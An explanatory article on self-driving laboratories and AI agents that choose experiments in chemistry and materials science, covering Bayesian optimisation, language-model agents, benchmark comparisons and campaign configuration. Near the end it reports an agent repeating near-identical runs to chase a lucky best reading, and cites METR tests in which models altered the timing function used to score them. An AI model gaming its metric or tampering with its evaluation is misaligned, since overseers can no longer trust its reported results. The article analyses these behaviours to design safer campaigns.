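# Closed experimental loops run by AI agents in chemistry and materials science

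## What a closed experimental loop is

In a closed experimental loop, software uses the results of each experiment run on laboratory equipment to choose the next one, without a person making each choice. Chemists use these loops to look for better reaction conditions, and materials scientists use them to look for useful substances such as catalysts, battery electrolytes and solar-cell layers. A self-driving laboratory runs such a loop with automated equipment, and an algorithm or an agent chooses the experiments. In this field, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by calling tools and responding to their output. Most new agents run on a language model.

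One reason to choose experiments carefully is that there can be too many to try them all. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an estimate for a chemical process that consists of a series of injections. Trying every option would take hours with one injection and about 10^47 years with 32.

### One cycle on a yield problem

Researchers divide the work into four stages and call one pass through them a design-make-test-analyse cycle. Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction between two compounds. Yield is the amount of product obtained divided by the most that the starting material could give, so 0.62 millimoles out of a possible 1.00 is 62%. The chemist is willing to vary the temperature, the amount of catalyst and the heating time. Twelve runs have already taken place, and the best of them gave 55%. Run 13 then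 goes like this:

| Stage | What goes in | Who or what acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The goal, the permitted ranges and twelve earlier results | An optimising program or an agent | Conditions for run 13: 80 °C, 2% catalyst, 30 minutes |
| Make | Those conditions as machine instructions, with solvent, reagents and a clean vial | A liquid-handling robot and a heating block | A vial of reaction mixture |
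| Test | A small sample from the vial | A chromatograph, which separates the mixture and records a peak for each component | A raw data file |
| Analyse | The data file and a calibration curve | Analysis software or the agent | A yield of 62%, added to the list of results |

The loop closes at the last cell, because the design of run 14 uses thirteen results instead of twelve. A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one stated objective. The chemist chose the goal and the ranges at the start of the campaign and need not choose anything again until it ends.

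Design and analysis are the dry, computational side of the loop, and making and testing are the wet, physical side. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) calls the software between the two sides orchestration software. It coordinates the equipment and collects the data.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) splits the same cycle into seven steps. The extra steps mostly cover transitions between stages, such as translating the chosen experiment into a protocol that machines can execute or updating the model after analysis. King treats every transition as a place where the loop can fail. A valid design can be translated into the wrong instructions for an instrument, or a robot can drop a vial despite receiving the right command. In the yield example, a pump that drew air instead of catalyst solution would produce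 a low yield, and the optimiser would then steer away from 80 °C without good reason.

### Automation, screening and software-only agents

Many laboratories have robots but no closed loop. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the mid-twentieth century and to machines such as Merrifield and Stewart's automated peptide synthesiser. Such a machine joins amino acids in an order its operator sets beforehand, and a poor first peptide does not change how it makes the second. This is fixed automation. King likewise holds that automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when the selection and interpretation of experiments are part of a feedback loop.

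High-throughput screening is harder to distinguish from a closed loop because it can use the same hardware. A screening robot might test 96 combinations of temperature, catalyst and time on one 96-well plate, but all of them are chosen before the first result comes in. If a person then studies the results and plans another plate, that person supplies the feedback. Eve, a drug-discovery robot from 2015, also screened compounds, but it was a closed loop because its software used earlier results to choose which compounds to test next.

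*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) gave an early measurement of the value of feedback by comparing three ways of choosing experiments on yeast genes. Choosing experiments based on the system's current hypotheses cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with human performance. The task was to reconstruct parts of a single metabolic pathway, so the ratios are a poor guide to other problems, although one would expect feedback to lower the cost.

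Software-only agents use feedback from their experiments but do no physical lab work. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system for machine-learning research, goes from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript, and all its experiments are computations. Similarly, an agent that tuned a simulated reaction yield could have a formally closed loop without showing whether the reaction worked in the lab.

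### Hard cases

An experimental loop is closed if software picks each experiment and reads each result, even if a person carries the plates from the robot to the measuring instrument, because that person makes no decisions about the experiments. Brown and colleagues likewise count workflows with human steps as self-driving laboratories, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes the company Atinary's platform as a loop in which "scientists or robotic systems" carry out the experiments. Ross King applied much the same test to an early robot scientist, saying in Process Engineering's *Robot baker* (2004) that there was "no human intellectual input in the design of the experiments" or in the interpretation of the data.

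The loop stops when the person carrying the plates goes home, and plates can get swapped. The loop is no longer closed if the carrier starts leaving out plates that look pointless or rerunning ones whose results look odd, because a person is then selecting experiments, regardless of what the software's log contains.

Suppose that a person has already made 200 polymer films and the agent chooses only which film to measure next, and with which instrument. If a measurement counts as an experiment, this is also a closed loop, though a smaller one, because results still decide the next experiment. Chen and colleagues treat it as a distinct type of problem, in which the agent divides a budget between cheap screening tests and expensive confirmatory ones and decides when to stop. The agent cannot make new films, so it cannot find the best composition if that composition is not among the 200.

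Small loops can run inside larger ones. According to Aberystwyth University, its Robot Scientist measured the growth of yeast cultures at intervals of under 25 minutes, and after each reading the software decided whether to end that culture. In the larger loop, the growth results changed the weights on competing hypotheses, and the software could order another round of experiments. It therefore helps to know which stages and choices a given "closed loop" includes. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the best current laboratories "fenced-in explorers", which are quick and reliable inside a well-defined search space but limited to hypotheses that their equipment can test.

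Sisson (2026) visited the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, for the press article *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, and reported both that each result feeds the next experiment and that people decide what to test next. Probably people choose the campaigns and the agent chooses the experiments within them, which would make both statements true.

### Why the wet side is different

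A program that searches for the best settings of another program can try thousands in a minute, but laboratory experiments are much slower. The mobile robot that Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported in 2020 ran 688 experiments in eight days, an average of one every 17 minutes, which is fast for a laboratory. Brown and colleagues used AdaCarbon to explore six variables of a carbon dioxide reactor in fewer than 40 experiments, while a grid with only two settings per variable would need 64. With so few experiments, there is little room for wasted runs, and a single slow step can remove the advantage of automating the rest.

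Results are also noisy. If the chemist in the yield example repeated run 13 exactly, the result might be 59% or 64%, because samples, instruments and room conditions vary a little. Brown and colleagues point out that people often recognise an outlier by eye. A planning algorithm, however, needs an explicit estimate of the uncertainty. Repeating runs averages out noise but not drift, which happens as instruments lose calibration, reagents age and batches differ. Run 40 may therefore not be comparable with run 1, even at identical settings.

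An agent also can't return a vial that has spent an hour at 120 °C to its earlier state, the way it could restart a crashed program from a saved copy. Chen and colleagues stress this irreversibility for soft matter, such as gels and polymers, where the order and timing of steps shape the material's internal structure. Two samples with the same recipe can behave differently because of how a person or machine handled them, and the agent may never observe the difference.

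Many of the problems are more mundane. Coley mentions sticky powders and viscous liquids, and compares AI-generated recipes to a classroom game in which children tell a robot, step by step, how to make a sandwich, because the instructions omit what the writer took for granted. Sisson reports that a jammed rack or spilled sample halts work at the A-Lab and triggers an alert to a graduate student, who logs in from bed and checks the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

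### What a language model adds

Most self-driving laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that weighs the predicted result of each candidate against the uncertainty of the prediction. In the yield example, such a program takes in a list of numbers and returns a temperature, a catalyst amount and a time. People must first choose these variables, set their ranges and write the code that turns the returned values into commands for a pump and a heater.

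A language-model agent can take over some of that preparation. It can take a goal in plain English, search the literature and the instrument manuals, write the control code, call a separate optimiser for the numerical work and read the error message when a pump stalls. Coscientist, a 2023 system, combined internet and documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. In King's view, agents reduce the amount of software a laboratory must write for each task but must meet a higher standard of reliability, since a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or endanger people.

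A language model introduces new kinds of error. An optimiser that searches between 40 and 120 °C cannot propose 400 °C, and its worst choice within the range wastes a run. A language model writes free text and code, so it can misstate a boiling point or send a volume in the wrong units, and the instruction will look as well formed as a correct one. King's list of errors includes false statements, invented references and plausible hypotheses that no experiment supports. Chen and colleagues add that an ungrounded model's suggestions are hard to reproduce and prone to breach safety or feasibility limits in subtle ways. They recommend that the model only propose actions, while conventional software checks them, executes them and logs what happened. They also regard Bayesian optimisation as a strong baseline. For a problem with three numerical variables, it is hard to see what a language model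 would add to the choice of run 14 itself.

### From Adam to language-model agents

According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to have an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. The first full loop came from Britain's Robot Scientist project, whose machine Adam studied the genetics of baker's yeast. Adam held competing hypotheses about gene function in logical form, chose experiments that would discriminate between them, grew the yeast strains, measured their growth and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes hardware that needed a technician only to add consumables and remove waste. King calls Adam the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries. He led the project, so he is not a neutral judge, but the paper also reports that people confirmed Adam's conclusions through manual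 experiments.

Materials science followed later, partly because powders, slurries and solids are harder for robots to handle than the liquids of a biology laboratory. ARES, a system for growing carbon nanotubes, appeared in 2016 and ran more than 600 experiments. In 2020, Cooper's group at Liverpool left the instruments of a conventional laboratory in place and sent a free-roaming robot from one to the next. The robot searched ten variables for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen, and Brown and colleagues report that it found catalysts six times as active as the starting formulations.

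Language-model agents began to appear in 2023, first Coscientist and then ChemCrow, which connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools. The A-Lab's first major paper was also published in 2023, and it later had to be corrected after outside researchers questioned its claims of new materials.

### Who runs these laboratories in late 2026

Most published systems still come from universities and public institutes. The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab together. The Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto has a $200 million Canadian federal grant and builds self-driving laboratories for materials and molecules. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology also have self-driving laboratories.

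Private investors have quickly put in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Brown and colleagues. Atinary has a self-driving laboratory in Boston. A sceptical forum post, *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, reports that Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and FutureHouse are hiring people to build automated experimental systems, and that Google DeepMind is advertising jobs for automated laboratories in London. Companies also work with public institutions. Lila Sciences' *Powering American Science* reports three first-phase awards, each shared with a national laboratory or a university, under the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that links supercomputers and AI to the national laboratories' instruments.

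Lila is also Amazon's partner in the newest large commitment, Amazon Discovery Labs. Under this programme of up to $100 million, announced on 1 December 2026, Amazon's research teams will use Lila's AI and robotic laboratories. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), which credits Amazon as its source, describes an ordinary closed loop in which AI suggests the most useful next experiment, robots run it and the result informs the next suggestion. The programme starts with data-centre cooling, lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport, heat-sealable packaging coatings and the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Amazon plans to open the system to other companies in the second half of 2027.

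The announcement contains plans but no results yet. Its one unusual feature is that a material counts as a discovery only once it works in real use, as when a coolant stays stable at the scale of a full data centre. A trial of that size can hardly take place in every cycle, so the loop will presumably have to optimise a quicker laboratory measurement, which Brown and colleagues call a proxy objective. The value of the programme will depend on how well that measurement agrees with performance in real use.

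## How the next experiment is chosen

In the yield example, either an optimising program or an agent could have chosen the conditions for run 13. An optimising program scores the permitted conditions with a formula and picks the highest-scoring ones to run. A language-model agent reads the earlier results as text and reasons about which conditions to try next. Some newer systems combine the two, with an agent that sets up an optimiser and intervenes when something goes wrong.

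### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation has two parts. The first is a surrogate model, a statistical model that uses the runs so far to predict the result at any other permitted conditions. It gives each prediction as a mean m and a standard deviation s, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so s is small near conditions the robot has already tried and large far from them.

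The second part is an acquisition function, a rule that turns m and s into a single score. A common one is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a run would beat the best result so far, f, if a run that falls short counts as zero:

EI = (m − f) P(z) + s p(z), where z = (m − f) / s

P is the cumulative normal distribution, so P(z) is the probability that the run beats f. The normal density p(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A higher predicted mean or a larger uncertainty raises the score.

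Suppose the chemist's best yield so far is 70% and two candidates remain. The surrogate predicts 72% for condition A, with a deviation of 2, and 65% for condition B, with a deviation of 12.

- For A, z = 1, so P(z) = 0.84 and p(z) = 0.24. EI = 2 × 0.84 + 2 × 0.24, or about 2.2.
- For B, z = −0.42, so P(z) = 0.34 and p(z) = 0.37. EI = −5 × 0.34 + 12 × 0.37, or about 2.7.

The rule selects B. A would probably beat 70%, but its average gain when it did would be only 2.6 points. B has a one-in-three chance of beating 70%, with an average gain of 8 points if it does. The choice depends heavily on the uncertainty estimate. If the surrogate had given B a standard deviation of 10 instead of 12, B's score would have been 2.0 and the rule would have selected A.

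After the run, the program adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and scores the candidates again. A campaign usually begins with a few random or evenly spread runs because the surrogate needs some initial data. If the robot runs a whole batch at once, the program must also pick a varied set, as Chen and colleagues note, because eight nearly identical runs would add little more information than one. This method is the standard against which researchers compare language models, but not every laboratory uses it. The A-Lab's algorithm, for example, ranks reaction routes.

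### What one false high reading does

Suppose B's true yield is 63%, but an impurity overlaps with the product's peak and the analysis software reports 85%. Condition C is close to B. In the surrogate, the results at B and C have a correlation of 0.8, and measurements vary by about 2 points. The table compares what happens next with what would have happened after a correct reading.

| | Before B runs | After a true reading of 63% | After a false reading of 85% |
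|---|---|---|---|
| Best result so far (f) | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| Condition A | mean 72, deviation 2, EI 2.2 | mean 72, deviation 2, EI 2.2 | mean 72, deviation 2, EI 0.0 |
| Condition C | mean 62, deviation 12, EI 1.8 | mean 60.4, deviation 7.4, EI 0.3 | mean 77.6, deviation 7.4, EI 0.6 |
| Next run | B | A | C |

The false reading raises the result to beat from 70% to 85%, which A has practically no chance of exceeding. It also makes B's neighbours look better than they are. The reading was 20 points above the surrogate's prediction for B, so the surrogate raises its prediction for C by 78% of that difference (the correlation of 0.8, slightly reduced for measurement noise).

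Running C only partly corrects the problem. A result near 60% would lower the predictions around B, but if the program takes f to be the highest raw reading, f stays at 85% and A's score stays near zero. Some programs instead use the surrogate's estimate for the best tested condition. Repeating B then helps, though slowly. Readings of 85% and 63% average 74%, still above A's predicted 72%, and only a second repeat would lower the average to about 70%. Discarding the bad reading would be quicker, but a person or a program first has to recognise that it is bad.

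### How a language-model agent chooses

A language-model agent receives the goal, the permitted conditions and the earlier results as text. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) asked their models to look for trends, form a hypothesis, explain their reasoning and then propose the next conditions. A model can draw on the chemistry in its training data as well as the earlier results, and an agent with a search tool can also look up papers.

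The Liverpool robot's search for hydrogen-producing catalysts shows why this might help. Three of its ten possible ingredients were dyes, and all three made the reaction worse. The Bayesian program soon stopped adding them. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program had learned about each dye separately, and would have had to consider 100 dyes one by one. After three bad dyes, a chemist would suspect that a fourth was not worth trying, and a language model can make the same guess.

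A language model has no built-in m and s. Unless it writes code to calculate them, it weighs promise against uncertainty only in the text it generates, and many studies have found that language models' stated uncertainties are poorly calibrated. It can also repeat experiments it has already run. MacKnight and colleagues told their models never to do this, but some did it often and got worse results.

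One response is to keep the Bayesian procedure and replace only the surrogate. In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) give a language model earlier runs as worked examples and have it predict new results with uncertainty estimates, without retraining.

### Agents that run an optimiser

Hybrids differ in how much control the agent has. In BORA, which Cissé and colleagues tested, a fixed rule determines whether the Bayesian optimiser or the language model picks the next point. Normally the optimiser does. When progress stalls and uncertainty is high, the language model proposes its own points, and in an intermediate mode it picks from the optimiser's suggestions.

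*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more control. The agent, Sara, can accept, adjust or override the optimiser's proposal. It can also narrow the search range, switch to another acquisition function or turn an objective into a constraint mid-campaign. On benchmark problems, Sara matched standard Bayesian optimisation without background knowledge and did better with plain-language hints. The tests involved no laboratory work.

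*La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed example with real equipment, a system from the University of Toronto and its partners. A user states a goal in ordinary language. One agent interprets it, and a second writes a program that connects a Bayesian optimiser to the laboratory equipment. The program runs the repetitive part of the loop by itself and alerts the first agent when something needs interpretation or a change of plan. A separate service stores the results, so the agents can rewrite the campaign without losing earlier data.

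In one physical campaign, Óptima had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met a surface at 65° ± 1°. The program written by the second agent recorded every failed run as 180°, far from the target. The first failure was a recipe with 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not make, and the optimiser's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures came at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. Those recipes were fine, but a backlight had shifted, so the image software could no longer find the droplet's edge. The program again recorded 180°, which steered the search away from a promising region.

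When Óptima reviewed the results, it recognised that its own system's program was wrong to count failed measurements as bad results instead of missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid results and had the program retry failed measurements. The best angle improved from 71.4° to 68.1°, and a last experiment that the agent chose reached 67.8°, still outside the target. The human experimentalist found the shifted backlight, but nobody told the agent about it during the campaign.

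### Language models against optimisers on stored data

In the largest comparison of the two approaches, MacKnight and colleagues tested 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI against six versions of Bayesian optimisation. Instead of running new experiments, they used six published datasets in which chemists had measured reaction results across a whole grid of options, such as catalysts, solvents and bases. When a method chose a combination, the researchers looked up the recorded result. They ran 20 campaigns per method on each dataset.

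The best language models generally matched or beat the optimisers on the five datasets with a single objective. Their lead was clearest where good conditions were rare. On one dataset, the methods' results barely differed because even random choices found conversions close to 100%.

The models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers point out that the models also did well on a recently published set of amide couplings that was unlikely to be in the training data. That makes simple recall less likely, although general knowledge of amide coupling would help because the reaction is very well studied.

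Bayesian optimisation kept its advantage on the sixth dataset, where the goal was to increase the yield of one product while limiting another. The chemistry was less familiar, and the dataset often held several conflicting measurements for the same conditions. The language models looked worst when the researchers scored each choice by its lowest measurement and best when they used the highest. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to single high readings. If so, a campaign that switched from an optimiser to a language model could still be misled by the false 85%.

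They recommend language models for problems with many named options and few good answers. They prefer Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings such as temperature, for problems with several objectives at once, and for unfamiliar chemistry.

The Liverpool group ran its comparison in a simulation of its hydrogen experiment, with ten ingredients and 150 simulated experiments per campaign. Averaged over 20 campaigns, plain Bayesian optimisation ended with a catalyst that produced 11.6 micromoles of hydrogen per hour. Hybrids using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 reached 25.3 and 25.1, out of a possible 28.4.

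That gap probably overstates the value of the language models' reasoning. Plain Bayesian optimisation tested random mixtures in its first 50 experiments, while the language models chose the hybrids' first 50. The scores after 25 experiments, 0.6 for the plain optimiser and 10.5 for the o3 hybrid, therefore compare a language model with random selection. Some models also found the group's own paper on this chemistry and took from it the advice to avoid dyes and add bases. A stronger version of Bayesian optimisation narrowed the gap but did not close it. In some settings, language models working alone matched or beat the hybrids, so it is unclear how much the optimiser contributed.

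### Whether the agent uses its results

A language model could do well in these tests by making good guesses from the start and ignoring the results of its experiments. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) checks for this by shuffling the results before showing them to the agent, so that each experiment comes with the outcome of a different one. An agent that learns from its experiments should then do worse.

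The task was to find genes with a strong effect on a cell when switched off. The agent could choose from more than 18,000 genes, in five rounds of 128, and the researchers looked up the outcomes in archived data. Shuffling the results made no consistent difference to how many relevant genes the agent found. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found an average of 59.4 on one dataset with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On the other four datasets, the corresponding figures were 78.8 and 79.4, 43.8 and 42.0, 31.6 and 33.8, and 51.8 and 57.6. Results were similar with two smaller open models.

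The test would mean little if the results held no useful information, so the researchers also gave conventional methods the smaller models' own numerical representations of the genes. On the first dataset, Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process found 147.8 relevant genes, while the agent based on the small Llama model found 39.4. The results on that dataset clearly held useful information, although the same method did worse than the agent on three of the other four datasets. The researchers also built a hybrid in which the language model names a few promising genes and a conventional search tests similar ones. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one version of the hybrid found 179.4 relevant genes on the first dataset. That fell to 76 when random starting genes replaced the model's choices, so the model's prior knowledge helped a good deal.

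The models in Gupta and colleagues' shuffling test are now old, and they had no tools. That test spoiled the feedback but left the model's prior knowledge intact. In November 2026, Qin, Wu and colleagues published *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, which in effect reversed the test by keeping the feedback and hiding the subject of the experiment, so that prior knowledge of it was of little use.

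A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match the light absorption of a hidden target mixture, and an instrument measured each mixture's absorption at three wavelengths. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was given only variables called x and y and was not told that they stood for dyes and colours. It could write and run Python code. Each method had one campaign for each of three targets, and each campaign consisted of 48 new physical experiments over about four hours.

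| Target | Experiments Bayesian optimisation needed | Experiments the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent almost certainly used its results to decide what to do next. It began with an equal mixture of all four liquids, tried each liquid alone, and then fitted curves to the measurements, including curves that level off at high concentrations. It had Bayesian optimisation software available but never used it.

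The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent is the better optimiser. The Bayesian program had to start with 12 random mixtures, and the agent had matched two of the three targets before its twelfth experiment. A better choice of starting mixtures might have removed much of the difference. Each method also had only one campaign per target, and by the end the Bayesian program had come closer to the second target than the agent had. The result still goes against the advice to prefer Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings, at least for an agent that can write code.

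Later in the campaigns, once the agent had concluded that the remaining mismatch was only measurement noise, it kept repeating almost the same mixture to get a lucky reading. For the third target, it ran simulations to work out the best way to do this. This was a sensible way to raise the score, which was based on the best single match, but it taught the agent nothing more about the dyes. A yield campaign that rewards the highest single reading gives an agent the same incentive.

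### Agents against chemists

Two groups have compared agents with human experts in new physical experiments. The first group, Müller and colleagues, compared a campaign that the agent Óptima set up and supervised with one that people directed. Both campaigns used Bayesian optimisation on the same flow-chemistry robot and the same light-driven reaction. Óptima stopped after 23 experiments with a best yield of 58.8%, up from a best of 30.0% in its six starting runs. The human-directed campaign ran 50 experiments and reached 70.9%.

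The agent's campaign cost 13% less, mostly because it ran fewer experiments, even though the language model cost more than the chemistry. By the time the human-directed campaign had spent as much on materials as the agent's, it had already reached a yield of 63.9%. However, the agent's best conditions used less reagent, and only two of its runs gave no product, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign. Comparing yield alone is also slightly unfair to the agent, because in 14 of its 23 runs it was trying to improve a score for environmental friendliness as well.

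The Liverpool group set a harder problem in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026), in which a robot searched for hydrogen-producing mixtures chosen from 25 possible ingredients. After 23 shared batches, a team of experts and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each had 160 more experiments. The experts tried more varied mixtures, and their best catalyst was more active on average than the best from either of two language-model runs. People also had to catch errors in the model's reasoning that had triggered no warning. The model was faster, needing about one hour to think about its experiments compared with the experts' 34.7 person-hours, and its experiments ran at twice the rate.

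The researchers also restarted the model 20 times at two points in the campaign and compared its proposals. In the first batch, one combination of four ingredients appeared in 2 of 320 proposals. By batch 24, when the model could see the earlier results, it appeared in 194. The model was clearly responding to the record of past experiments, unlike the agents in the gene test. But it had settled on one family of mixtures, even though it had been instructed to look for large improvements and not to search too narrowly around the current best. The combination behind the experts' best catalyst differed by only one ingredient from the one proposed 194 times, but appeared in only 2 of the 320 proposals.

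The group instructed the model to check for noise, repeat some experiments and prefer mixtures that performed consistently well over those with a single high reading. The repeats used part of the experimental budget. By inspecting the raw data, the researchers found that the hydrogen detector stopped responding properly above a certain level, a fault the repeats could not have revealed. The strongest catalysts in the first 20 batches may therefore have looked weaker than they were. The team cut the illumination time from 60 minutes to 15 and spent three batches measuring the best mixtures again.

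## Setting up a campaign: objectives, limits and the division of work among agents

A campaign's configuration is everything that people fix before the first run. In the Liverpool contest between chemists and a language model, for example, people chose the ingredients, the number of experiments and the illumination time before the model made its first proposal. A complete configuration covers the objective, the metric for progress towards it, the search space, the allowed reagents and methods, the budget, the stopping rule, the conditions for calling a person, and what each agent can see and do. A person approves the campaign limits, which are the objective, metric, methods, materials and budget, before the agent may act.

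If an agent can change a setting during the campaign, the configuration needs a rule for how. For example, the rule might let the agent raise its own maximum temperature by 10 °C at a time, but never above 140 °C.

The search space is the set of experiments the agent may choose from. At Berkeley Lab (2025), a robotic system called AutoBot looked for ways to make good perovskite films in humid air. Perovskites are a family of crystals used in solar cells and LEDs. AutoBot's search space had four settings: when to add a crystallisation agent, how hot to heat the film, how long to heat it, and the humidity. Another robot, Robowski, had the objective of making perovskite nanocrystals that glow deep blue, at wavelengths below 465 nanometres. It could use twelve metal chlorides, and *Autonomous robotic exploration of deep-blue perovskite NCs achieving near-unity PLQY* puts the number of possible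 combinations at about 100,000. At Robowski's pace of roughly 200 a day, trying them all would take about 500 days.

A narrow search space can leave out the best answer. In MIT's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, Li, one of the developers of a system called CRESt, complains that a basic optimiser told to use platinum, palladium and iron "only changes the ratio of those elements". A wide search space can include liquids too thick for the robot's pipettes or mixtures that nobody has checked for safety.

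### A complete specification

The table sets out a configuration for the yield example, in which a chemist combines compounds A and B to make a product, P.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the conditions that give the highest yield of P |
| Metric | Yield of P, from its chromatograph peak and a calibration curve made with purified P |
| Second metric | Unreacted A. Together, A and P must not account for more than 100% of the A supplied, give or take 3 points |
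| Search space | 40–120 °C; 0.5–5% catalyst; 10–120 minutes of heating |
| Reagents | A (1.00 millimole per vial), B (1.20 millimoles), one catalyst, and anisole as solvent, which boils at 154 °C |
| Methods | Dispense, seal, heat while stirring at 500 revolutions per minute, cool to 25 °C, sample, run the stored chromatography method |
| Controls | In each batch, one vial without B, heated at the best conditions so far, and one solution of P of known concentration |
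| Budget | 40 search reactions in five batches of eight, three final repeats, 50 millimoles of A, five working days |
| Stopping rule | Stop searching after five batches, or after two batches in a row raise the best yield by less than 2 points. Then repeat the best conditions three times and report the average |
| Failed runs | Record as missing, with the reason. Retry at most two in the whole campaign |
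| Call a person if | The vial without B shows more than 1% yield, the known solution reads more than 3 points off, two runs in a batch fail, or the two metrics conflict |
| The agent can see | The objective, all results, the raw files, instrument status and manuals |
| The agent can do | Propose conditions within the search space and request retries. It cannot change the analysis code, calibration or limits, or delete results |

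The 40 search reactions, three repeats and five vials without B use 48 millimoles of A, so the budget leaves enough for only two retries. Recording failures as missing avoids the mistake made in the Óptima droplet campaign, where the program treated failed measurements as very bad results. Reporting an average of repeats removes much of the reward for a single lucky reading. Separate software has to enforce the rule in the last row, because a language model can fail to follow an instruction.

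Agents may need to be given suitable ranges for even routine settings such as stirring speed. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that turns a plain-language request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Its agents often left out settings such as heating and stirring, apparently because they had not been given suitable ranges for the shaker speed or the temperature.

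Many campaigns have more than one objective. North Carolina State University (2025) describes a multi-robot laboratory called Rainbow that optimises several optical properties of nanocrystals at once. Chen and colleagues list three ways to handle multiple objectives, each of which would lead to a different result in the yield campaign. The chemist could combine the objectives into one score, for example by subtracting a point of yield for every extra 0.5% of catalyst, set a hard limit on one, such as no more than 2% catalyst, or ask for the best yield at each catalyst level and choose among the results afterwards.

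### When the metric rewards an impurity

Suppose P is a yellow dye. A chromatography run takes 20 minutes, so the chemist measures absorbance at 400 nanometres instead, which takes seconds. Absorbance measures how much light of a given wavelength a sample absorbs, and in a dilute solution it is proportional to concentration. The chemist dilutes every sample so that a 100% yield of dye would read 1.00, and tells the agent to maximise the reading.

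But when the mixture gets hot, some A turns into a brown by-product that absorbs five times as strongly as the dye at this wavelength. The reading is then the dye's yield plus five times the fraction of A that became by-product.

| Conditions | Yield of dye | A turned into by-product | Absorbance at 400 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C, 30 minutes | 62% | 1% | 0.62 + 0.05 = 0.67 |
| 100 °C, 60 minutes | 55% | 5% | 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80 |
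| 120 °C, 120 minutes | 40% | 12% | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 |

The agent settles on 120 °C and reports a yield of 100%, although the true yield has dropped to 40%. Repeating the run would not reveal the error, because the by-product forms every time.

The agent can reach this result without cheating, and a Bayesian optimiser would reach it too. Tampering with the evaluation is a separate problem. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the AI evaluator METR in which language models altered the timing function used to evaluate them. Barring the agent from the analysis code would prevent that sort of exploit, but it would not help in the dye campaign, where the code works exactly as the chemist intended.

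A second metric helps if the by-product affects it differently. For example, at 500 nanometres the yellow dye absorbs almost no light but the brown by-product still absorbs, so a reading there that rises with temperature would reveal the problem. If the by-product were the same yellow as the dye, the chemist would need the chromatograph to separate them. As a compromise, the chemist could measure absorbance for every sample and use the chromatograph only for the best one in each batch.

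A blank is a sample that lacks something needed to form the product. A blank of pure solvent would reveal a dirty plate or a shifted baseline, but not a by-product of the reactions. A vial with A and catalyst but no B cannot contain any dye, so if it reads 0.60 after two hours at 120 °C, the colour must come from something else. The same vial heated for half an hour at 80 °C would read only about 0.05 and might pass, so the specification requires the blank to be run under the best conditions found so far. Even then, the blank would not detect a by-product that forms only when B is present.

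Known-answer samples test the measurement. Purified dye at half strength should read 0.50, and a different reading would point to a failing lamp or a dilution error. Purified dye would not reveal the by-product, because it contains none. A more useful sample for this campaign would be a finished mixture from 120 °C in which the chromatograph had already measured a 40% yield. The plate reader would give a reading of 1.00, and the mismatch with the known yield would reveal the problem.

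### From one agent to nineteen

One program can do all the agent's work in a campaign, or several can share it. *MatOS* (2026) observes that research agents for chemistry and materials differ mainly in how they organise their capabilities.

Coscientist is the classic example of one agent with tools. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of Planner and four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up instrument documentation and carry out an experiment. The design was not purely a single agent, because the web search module was a second language model.

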